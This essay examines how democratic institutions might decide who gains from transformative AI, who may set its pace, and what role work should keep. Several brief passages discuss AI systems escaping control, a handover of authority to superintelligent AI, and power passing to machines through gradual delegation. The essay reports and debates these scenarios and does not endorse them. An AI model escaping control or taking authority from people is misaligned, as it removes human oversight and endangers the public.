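# Democratic institutions and the questions of distribution, legitimacy and meaning raised by transformative AI

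## Transformative AI and three questions for democracies

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to or greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. If it arrives, democracies will have to decide who gets the gains, who may set its pace, and what people should live for if machines can do much of their work. Engineers and economists know much that is relevant to these decisions, but it is a separate question whether they should make them, or whether elected politicians would do better.

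### What the words mean

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the term "transformative AI" roughly the sense above in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses his definition alongside three later ones and describes all four as somewhat ambiguous, because none specifies what would count as a change on that scale.

Economists have since tried to define transformative AI more precisely. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it by its effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. According to the summary in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI counts as transformative when it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In the United States the average has been very roughly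 1 per cent a year, so the threshold would be something like 3 to 5 per cent. At that rate, the output of a given workforce and stock of machines would double in 14 to 23 years, instead of about 70. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which machines must perform every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided.

The difference between these two versions matters for politics because productivity could grow at four times the old rate while most adults still worked for wages, but under full automation they might not. Karnofsky's broad wording covers both cases.

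Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is a matter of ability, where transformative AI is a matter of effects, and either could come without the other. Competent but unremarkable software in every office might transform an economy. A superintelligent system might change rather little for years if its discoveries had to wait for laboratory trials and permits. The economist Ben Jones makes roughly this argument in a 2025 conference volume, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, report: physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption hold back even unlimited machine intelligence. (The organisers had asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest humans, each working 10 to 100 times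 faster. That is close to superintelligence.)

By December 2026, AI's abilities were well ahead of its measured effect on the economy. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean community blog certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By September, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

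The labour market had changed much less. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that revised employment data showed no widespread displacement, though the shortfall in jobs that it attributes to AI had widened to 19 per cent for young workers. Most of the decisions below are therefore made in advance, while transformative AI is still partly a forecast.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement titled *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release of the same name (2026) listed sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories, and a later count found seventeen. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed.

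The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work out the economics of transformative AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing humans and benefiting society. The text proposes no tax, law or agency. Axios, in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), attributed the breadth of support to this vagueness. Paul Krugman signed from the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right.

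John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the request absurd because policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He wrote that nobody had steered the steam engine, that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it, and that pre-emptive state direction was killing technology in Europe. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, replied to critics that the industry already has a direction. He considers its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) to be, in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work.

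Much of this depends on whether AI development has a course it would follow if nobody steered it. Cochrane treats development by competing firms as the natural state of affairs, which governments then disturb, while Acemoglu regards the present course as a choice that a few firms have already made. Cochrane's example of the steam engine supports his argument less than he supposes. No ministry directed James Watt, but the British parliament did pass a Factory Act in 1833 that limited child labour in textile mills, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. Korinek argues for haste because earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, and AI may give them a few years. Cochrane's point about ignorance still holds, however, because having less time does not make anyone better informed.

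The statement leaves the public off its list of those who must act and mentions "society" only as the party that will benefit. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore, responds to this omission with a plan for worldwide consultation. A kinder reading of the statement is possible, since "policymakers" presumably include people whom voters elected and can dismiss. At least one signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted more. He wrote separately that societies must make "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, according to the Global News report *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*.

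### Distribution, legitimacy and meaning

Distribution concerns who receives the income, wealth, power and risks that AI produces. The concrete decision is how to tax and share the income from AI. Most people live mainly on wages, and most rich states rely heavily on taxing wages. In Pascual Restrepo's model, in the same conference volume, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, while labour's share of national income approaches zero. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that taxes on labour income could not function in such an economy. A legislature would then have to raise money from other sources, such as company profits, computing power or consumption, and decide whom to pay. Another chapter, by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, counts 7.2 million American workers, mostly clerical and administrative, whose jobs are highly exposed to AI and who are badly placed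 to adapt. A generous transfer would help them, and shareholders in AI companies might well fund it.

Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that this right exists. Here the question is who has the right to set the pace of AI development. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman added in a post that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should be (reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He did not say which body would make that decision.

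In practice the companies had been deciding for themselves. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted legislation to require risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Even if OpenAI's limit turned out to be exactly right, a patient waiting for a drug that faster AI might have found could still ask what right a group of companies had to make her wait. OpenAI seems to accept the force of this objection, since it wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that AGI "must be democratically governed".

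Meaning is what makes a life or an activity worthwhile to a person, beyond income and comfort. Democracies face a decision about the role of paid work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask in their research agenda whether work should keep its present social importance once machines can do nearly all of it. A government could subsidise jobs that machines might do, shorten the working week to spread the remaining jobs around, or pay everyone an income and leave them to find other purposes. The economist Betsey Stevenson, writing on the last possibility, draws a parallel with women who found purpose outside the household after appliances took over much of its labour. The July statement is less neutral on this question than it looks, because wanting AI that "complements humans" suggests a hope that human work will go on mattering. A person could, however, want the same thing simply to protect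 wages.

These decisions call for different kinds of settlement because people disagree about them in different ways. People disagree about distribution mainly because their interests conflict, though they may also disagree about what is fair. A clerk and a shareholder both want money and security, and more for one often means less for the other, so they can compromise on the amount or compensate the loser. Compromise is less useful in disputes about legitimacy, where the parties must first agree on who takes part in the decision and who has the final say. People disagree about meaning because they want different things. Someone who finds dignity in a job and someone who would gladly never work again could have identical incomes, agree on every fact about AI, and still want different laws on working hours.

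A single policy, such as a universal basic income, can raise all three questions. How large the income should be is a question of distribution, and whether parliament, a ministry or an AI company's foundation should decide that is a question of legitimacy. Whether recipients should have to look for work is partly a question of meaning, because it depends on what one thinks work is for.

Evidence can help rule out bad options in each of these disputes, but several options usually remain, and the evidence does not show which is best. If economists estimate that a tax on computing power would raise nothing, the argument about that tax is probably over. Safety researchers can estimate how likely a new model is to escape monitoring, and psychologists can record how people fare without jobs. But legislators cannot work out from a revenue estimate how much a country owes a displaced clerk, and knowing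 the probability of a disaster does not establish what probability is acceptable or who may accept it on behalf of everyone else. Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, which advises the government, reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), concluding that experts alone cannot determine AI's role and that the public must debate which values to protect and where the red lines lie.

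Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in the conference volume that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets for the first time. If they are right, who controls the AI matters much more.

### Four institutions, and what deliberation is

Democracies can decide such matters in several ways. Four come up often in arguments about AI, and they differ in who takes part, how much power the participants have and how long a decision takes.

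| Institution | How members come to sit on it | Powers | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters elect them | Binding laws, taxes, oversight of government | Months to years for a major law; days in an emergency |
| Expert body | A government or parliament appoints them for their knowledge | Usually advice; some regulators can also make binding rules within limits set by law | Weeks for a briefing, a year or more for a full inquiry |
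| Citizens' assembly | Organisers draw ordinary people by lot to mirror the population | Recommendations to the authority that convened it | Typically several weekends over some months, plus preparation |
| Referendum | No members: every eligible voter may take part | A yes or no (occasionally a choice of options) on a question that others drafted; binding in some countries, advisory in others | Weeks or months of campaigning, after the drafting |

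The times in the table are typical, and actual times vary widely. The British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, while the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. The table also shows that the institutions with the most power tend not to be the ones with the most knowledge of a question. Members of an assembly may study a question for months and have no means of enforcing their answer, while a referendum can bind a country even if its voters spent only a few hours on the question.

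Deliberation means weighing reasons together before deciding. It is easily confused with bargaining, voting and polling. Companies and unions might bargain over a proposed levy on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to pay for retraining office workers. The companies might offer to accept 2 per cent if the unions drop their demand for 5. Each side moves because of what the other can give or withhold, and neither has to be persuaded of anything. Voting adds up people's choices, however they reached them. A poll records what a sample of people think about the levy on a given day, based on whatever they already know, without requiring them to give reasons that others will test.

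Consultation is probably the practice closest to deliberation. An authority invites views, often with reasons, and then weighs them by itself. Landemore recounts that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Each user talked to the interviewer and not to the others. In deliberation, a clerk who favours the levy has to hear from the owner of a small software firm who fears it. Either may change their mind, or they may equally well keep their views and better understand why the other disagrees, and then they vote.

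Most real bodies mix deliberation, bargaining and voting. A parliamentary committee can deliberate over a clause before party managers bargain over it, and a citizens' assembly normally ends in a ballot. In a referendum, any deliberation has to happen in the months before the vote.

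## What makes a decision about AI legitimate

"Legitimacy" can mean the right to decide for other people, or those people's belief that someone has that right. A government may have the right to limit AI development even if most citizens think it does not, and a company founder may have the public's confidence without any right to act on its behalf. Polls can measure the belief but not whether it is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used the word for the belief alone. People may believe in a regime because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in its leader, or because they trust that it follows the law. Many philosophers instead use the word for the right, and ask what could justify one person's power over another.

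Legitimacy also differs from justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard. For example, a fairly elected parliament might vote to give clerks displaced by AI a miserly payment. The clerks could call the law unjust and campaign against it, but the parliament would still have had the right to pass it. Philip Pettit thinks a state can also impose a just social order and be illegitimate because of how it does so. On this view, a military government could tax AI companies and share out the money fairly, and still be illegitimate.

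### Participation, process and results

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input and output, and he later applied the scheme to the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from participation, as citizens vote and press their demands on those in power. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems they address. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output. It depends on whether that process is effective, accountable, transparent and open to the groups with a stake.

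Suppose a legislature requires frontier developers to obtain a licence before they train a very large model. The law's input legitimacy comes from the voters who elected the legislators, perhaps after a campaign in which AI was an issue. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether the committee published its evidence and gave unions and small software firms the same hearing as the largest developers. Its output legitimacy depends on whether the licences prevent accidents and do enough good to justify their drawbacks, and it may be years before anyone knows.

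Schmidt thinks that strong participation can partly make up for weak results, and good results for weak participation. A good process will not persuade people to accept bad policy or minimal participation, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one discredits the policy and the participation too. She illustrates this with cases from the EU but does not measure it, and her claim is partly about what the public will tolerate. If it holds for AI, good results might make up for the fact that nobody voted for a company, but they would not excuse a habit of deciding in secret.

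### Justifying power to people who disagree

Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, from *Political Liberalism* (1993), concerns coercive power, such as the power to fine a company or jail its directors. Officials use that power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse on principles acceptable to their common reason. The test applies to the constitution, so citizens need not agree with every law on AI.

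Rawls's principle of legitimacy limits the reasons that can support the most basic decisions. In November 2026 Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. An atheist could not reasonably accept that argument as the basis for a constitutional ban on rule by machines. Rawls would still let Moore make it, as long as someone in due course also offered reasons that do not depend on his faith, such as the value of self-government.

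David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that nobody has legitimate power over others unless its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes mad or vicious views, so a racist's objection to equal votes does not count. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but people disagree about who they are, and he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose one safety researcher really is the best judge of how fast AI should advance. Reasonable people may still doubt it, because they disagree about which experts to trust and what a good future would look like, so her expertise cannot justify her authority to them.

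Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it tends to do better than a random choice, and because citizens can see this without having to accept that some of them are the superiors of others. Results matter to him because a coin toss also treats everyone equally, yet it would be a poor reason to obey a law. His theory has difficulty determining which views are qualified to object. Someone who sincerely wants a superintelligence to govern may be neither mad nor vicious. If her view is qualified, she seems able to veto democracy, and if it is not, the theory excludes her view without considering her reasons.

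### "Who elected you?"

In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei that nobody had voted for so large a change to society. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

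Cooper only asked a question, but there is an argument behind it:

1. The heads of a few frontier developers decide how fast, and in what form, transformative AI arrives.
2. Their decisions impose large changes and serious risks on nearly everyone, including people who would refuse them.
3. Nobody has the right to impose such things on others without their authorisation.
4. In a democracy, people give that authorisation through elections, or through laws and officials answerable to those they elect.
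5. Voters did not elect the heads of these companies, and no elected body gave them the task.
6. So they have no right to make these decisions alone.

This does not imply that the decisions are bad or that a government would make better ones. Amodei accepts something close to the conclusion. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology. He favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, since a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

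The premise about authorisation is the most doubtful, because private decisions often transform the lives of people who had no say in them. The shipping container emptied the old docks of London and New York, and few people think its promoters needed a mandate from dockers. To keep the premise, a critic of the AI companies must identify a relevant difference, and the best candidate is catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dockers could demand compensation afterwards, but people killed by AI could not. The argument is therefore much stronger against risking people's lives than against risking their jobs, which democracies have usually let firms do, with taxes and benefits to soften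 the effects.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, from Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, goes further, arguing that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour at all, whereas companies that consult the public ask only how to adjust it. It also claims that no public would vote to build such AI. This is a prediction, and polls showing that people want more regulation do not establish it.

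### Customers, competition and existing law

A columnist at the conservative site Townhall replied that nobody elected Amodei or Altman "and no one should have". The columnist argues that companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products, to competitors, who will take those customers away, and to a government whose job is to regulate the effects of what they build. People consent to AI when they buy it, in this view, whereas people voting on new inventions would mostly express fear. The columnist repeats the remark often attributed to Henry Ford that people would have asked for faster horses. The columnist credits democracy with letting people consent to power and remove those who hold it, but says this doesn't make it good at running an economy.

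For many decisions this is a good reply. People don't need a parliament's permission to draft letters with a chatbot, for example. But purchases are much weaker evidence of consent when the buyer is not the person who bears the risk. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, says the skills a model needs to help make a biological weapon are usually the ones that help make vaccines (reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). If someone used a model to start an epidemic, a retired farmer who has never used AI could die of it. She cannot lower that risk by declining to subscribe, and she is not a customer who could switch to another company.

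Competition may even work against her. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that, without shared standards, more cautious developers would be at a disadvantage. A market in which developers lose customers by being cautious does not reliably penalize those who take bad risks, at least until the harm has happened.

The law protects the farmer better than the market does, though incompletely. Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes, but only up to what the company owns, and damages don't help people who have died. When the *60 Minutes* interview aired, Congress had not required commercial developers to test their models for safety. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the reply is stronger in Europe.

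A defender of the companies could still say that legislators are free to intervene, so their silence amounts to permission. David Hume mocked a similar idea in 1748, when followers of John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Legislators, unlike that man, can act, but their silence is evidence of permission only if they have considered the matter.

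Survey data also weaken the claim that customers consent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Among the heaviest users of AI, 63 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 per cent of those who had not used it in the past month (21 per cent of respondents). Evidently people can use AI often and still object to the rules under which companies make it.

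The Townhall columnist concedes that democracy belongs in "deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches". If a handful of developers can expose the farmer to a serious risk of death, they hold power over her, and by the columnist's own principle voters should have a say in how far that power reaches.

### A company that pauses without a mandate

Nobody elected OpenAI's leaders to train their models or to pause training in September 2026, but the pause seems to need less justification. A company that declines to build something normally exercises its own freedom and imposes nothing on others, and customers have no general right to a more capable model next month.

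The decision to resume is harder to justify, because it exposes other people to risk again. If the same executives decide in private that the danger has passed, the public has no part in the decision and cannot examine how it was made. Even a sound decision would then be weak on two of Schmidt's criteria.

An agreement among companies is different again, because it would limit what everyone else can have. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal of 30 November leaves limits on superintelligence to agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role. The proposal also does not settle who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. On the same day, Amodei proposed a law under which public agencies, or testers they license, could block the training or release of a model.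 Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. A patient who wanted a drug sooner could vote against the legislators responsible for that delay, whereas under OpenAI's proposal she would have to persuade companies that have no duty to listen to her.

### A legislature that hands decisions to AI

Suppose a parliament finds that an AI system awards disability benefits faster and with fewer mistakes than officials do, and passes a law giving the system the final decision. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers some support for this law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Raz thought the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. This test does not require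 the authority to be elected, or even human, though Raz did set limits on what any authority may order.

Estlund would ask what makes the system boss. The parliament could answer that it is still the boss itself, just as it is when it lets a central bank set interest rates. That answer holds only while the parliament can take the power back. If claimants can demand reasons and legislators can check the decisions and repeal the law, voters have lost little. But if the officials who once did the work have gone and nobody can tell whether the system is right, voters at the next election cannot undo the arrangement. Locke argued that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws at all, because it holds that power in trust from the people.

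In November 2026 AI leaders disagreed over a much larger version of this question. On 25 November Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it (summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought the outcome was good. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has consistently advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

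The case for handing control to AI systems rests mainly on results. *Obsolete*, which opposes a handover, puts that case well: if AI systems served our considered preferences far better than we could, leaving humans in charge might be like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. Some also think that a handover is coming anyway and that the sensible aim is therefore to make it safe.

Amodei rejected the idea the same day. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government or legitimate rule to become safer or more efficient. In his view the same goes for government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks are often desirable and sometimes dangerous to automate. For example, Anthropic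 does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

His opponents can point to earlier remarks. In February he told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to people. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks like surgery, and the older one is a forecast, not an endorsement. *The Straits Times* noted that his post addressed neither remark.

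Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that offering to cure cancer in return for "all agency and control" over the future was a terrible sales pitch. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he described how power could also pass to machines by accident, as competitive pressure leads companies to delegate a little more at a time. No legislature would vote on a transfer of power that happened this way.

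The named executives disagree less than the headlines suggested, since Amodei also opposes government by AI. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about control while selling much the same automation. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, similarly complained that Wang's post did not mention Meta slowing down or a government making it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and democratic government to set the agenda. The unnamed employees who reportedly favour a handover have not made their case in public, so it is hard to judge how much authority they would give up, or whether they would want voters to be able to reclaim it.

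### A country whose choice endangers others

Suppose that Americans vote, after a long and open debate, to let their companies build superintelligence as fast as they can. The decision does very well on both Scharpf's input legitimacy and Schmidt's throughput legitimacy. But if the systems escape control, people in Kenya and Portugal, who had no vote, may die as well. Democratic theorists often appeal in such cases to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

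The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. It requires choosing the voters before the decision is made, but whom the decision affects depends on what they decide. Robert Goodin, in a 2007 article, counted everyone whom any possible choice might affect and concluded that virtually everybody in the world should vote on virtually everything. The principle also doesn't necessarily favor a pause in AI development, since a Kenyan whom an AI-designed malaria drug would save has a stake in an American decision to stop.

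Amodei's coalition of elected governments would partly answer the objection by giving Portugal a say. But it would exclude the citizens of China, who would face the same danger and did not choose their unelected government. A treaty that included China would protect them better, though their government would represent them without having asked them.

For ordinary pollution, states have agreed to give affected neighbours a hearing but no vote or veto. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify its neighbours, give their public the same chance to comment as its own, and take the comments into account. That seems enough for a power station whose owner can compensate the neighbours, but it is less clearly enough for a risk of extinction, where compensation would be impossible. Some people therefore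 propose worldwide bodies, including a global citizens' assembly.

### Whom people trust

Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively or in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a survey of adults from February 2026. The table gives the percentages who had not too much confidence or none in each, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

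| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so much of the change probably reflects who held office. Pew asked about effectiveness, which is closer to output than to the right to rule. A person may think Congress will regulate AI badly and still think it is the proper body to regulate it.

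Many people seem to want the government to do more to regulate AI even though they lack confidence in its regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent said too much. In an earlier round, which overlapped with Pew's fieldwork in February, 65 per cent said too little. If 67 per cent of adults lacked confidence in the government's regulation and 65 per cent wanted more of it, at least about a third must have held both views. When asked who should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and a third were unsure.

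In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who works at IBM and used to work on governance at Meta, describes a crisis of legitimacy in both government and industry, and thinks that involving the public could repair it. Rose cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who credits new digital tools and a more open style of government with helping to raise citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. Taiwan also had a new president and a popular response to the pandemic in those years, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise was due to participation.

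Experiments can isolate the effect better. Researchers describe a political decision to a large sample of people and vary at random how it came about. Some read that politicians decided alone, and others that a citizens' assembly or similar body (a "mini-public") advised them first. Any difference in how legitimate the two groups find the decision is due to the description. *Scaling Up?* (2022), by Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova, used a survey experiment to study the many people who never sit on a mini-public, and found that they saw decision-making as more legitimate when one had taken part than when elected politicians acted alone.

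What politicians do with a mini-public's advice matters a good deal. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), ran an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary parliamentary process, a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government adopted all its recommendations. When the government did not adopt them, support was lower than with the ordinary process. Respondents in such a survey only read a short description of a decision, and a clerk who has lost her job to AI might be harder to win over, however well the mini-public did its work.

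## The argument that elected representatives are not competent to decide

Some critics argue that even a parliament with every right to govern AI should leave it alone if it would govern it badly. Adam Scott Wandt, who teaches public policy at John Jay College in New York, made this case in The Washington Times (2024). He recalled a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads". He also quoted Senator Ted Cruz's admission that "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area". Wandt would let markets and individuals decide.

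Embarrassing hearings prove little. A more careful version of the argument goes like this:

1. Good decisions about transformative AI require knowledge of AI.
2. Elected representatives lack that knowledge and cannot acquire it before they have to decide.
3. People who lack the knowledge a decision requires should not make it.
4. So elected representatives should not make the decisions about transformative AI.

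The argument applies even to intelligent, honest legislators. A diligent member with a law degree, forty other bills to follow and an election next year could still lack the knowledge or time to decide well, and a mistake about such a powerful technology may be impossible to undo.

### Four competences

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a "much more capable" model may help build its successor. A legislator voting on this proposal would need at least four kinds of competence.

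The representative has to understand the technology well enough to see why a model that helps build the next one might be dangerous, and what "much more capable" could mean. She has to choose between goals, because delaying the next model gives testers time to find a dangerous flaw but also delays any drugs the model might help discover. She has to judge advisers, since a company's scientist may tell her that 60 days is plenty while an independent one wants a year. Finally, she has to write and oversee the law, which includes defining what triggers the rule, choosing an agency to enforce it, setting a penalty large enough to deter a very rich company, and watching for developers who increase capability in steps too small to trigger it.

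Only the first of these is knowledge of AI in the ordinary sense. A machine-learning researcher would easily surpass the legislator in it but might be very bad at drafting. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, describe what effective office-holders need: enough knowledge across many policy areas to assess the arguments of experts and colleagues, and the skill to reach complicated agreements with other legislators. These are a generalist's abilities. Good decisions therefore require that somebody involved know about AI, but it is much less clear that everyone who votes must.

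### Ends and means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that ordinary citizens cannot learn enough social science to choose good policies. His solution, restated in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015), is a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, including how much of one good to give up for another, and legislators, officials and experts find the means. He leaves the aims to everyone because there is no publicly accepted expertise about them, and because an official ranking of people's moral judgement would favour some people's interests.

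In Christiano's scheme, legislators are among those who find the means of achieving political aims. For a technical subject, the legislature could instead set the aims and leave an agency to work out how to meet them. Parliament might decide that no model may help build its successor until the chance of losing control of it is below a certain level, and say how much delay to medical research it would accept in return. Testers and engineers would then work out whether reaching that level takes 60 days or 200. The decision would still require knowledge of AI, but most of that knowledge could come from outside parliament.

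Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks the people who set the aims could not tell whether anyone had achieved them. In *Values-Only Voting*, a 2017 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to sail. The owner can at least see whether he has reached Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles, they cannot tell whether the party failed or whether any other policy would have been worse. The waiting rule would be even harder to check. If five years passed without a disaster, voters could not tell whether the rule had prevented one or had delayed cancer drugs for nothing.

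Christiano has conceded part of this argument. He now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that someone is pursuing their aims, and that they can get it without much effort. Rival parties, interest groups and scientists with overlapping knowledge have reasons to raise the alarm when a party relies on bad science. For this to work, laypeople would have to recognise a serious alarm, itself a problem, and there would have to be enough knowledgeable people outside the AI companies to raise one.

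Brennan also doubts that anyone can separate ends from means. Parliament might accept a year's delay for a large cut in risk but not for a tiny one, so it needs the engineers' estimates before it can decide what it wants. The engineers make a value judgement whenever they decide how sure to be before calling a model safe. This is a serious problem for a strict division of labour, but it does not support handing the whole decision to experts. If choosing the means partly settles the ends, experts who choose the means are also settling questions on which they have no special standing. Under a looser arrangement, parliament would state a rough aim, hear what trade-offs it would involve, and revise it.

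### Whether legislators can learn in time

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and chaired the AI task force in the House of Representatives. He told AP that members regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, health and scientific subjects. Anyone who thinks computers are complicated, he said, should look at the rules for Medicaid and Medicare, the public health insurance programmes for Americans who are poor or over 65. Hardly any member masters those rules. Members rely on committees, staff and agencies, and could do the same for AI. His colleague Don Beyer enrolled in a master's course in machine learning at 73, but few members will follow him.

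One objection is that AI changes faster than Medicare. Wandt says that information about AI changes weekly, too fast for non-technical political groups to understand. This is a good objection to relying on members' knowledge of particular models, which can be out of date within months, but it matters less for the other competences. People's views on how to weigh safety against medical progress probably change more slowly, and a member who has learned to spot a self-interested witness on drug prices can use the same skill on AI.

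The speed of AI progress causes the most trouble for the wording of statutes. If a statute defines "much more capable" by a score on a particular test, the definition may be useless a year later. Leaving the definition to an agency avoids this problem, but Wandt's example of the Radio Act of 1927 suggests that it has its own dangers. Congress told a regulator to make sure that broadcasts served the "public interest". Wandt blames that mandate for the later fairness doctrine, a rule meant to balance viewpoints, which he says chilled free speech for decades.

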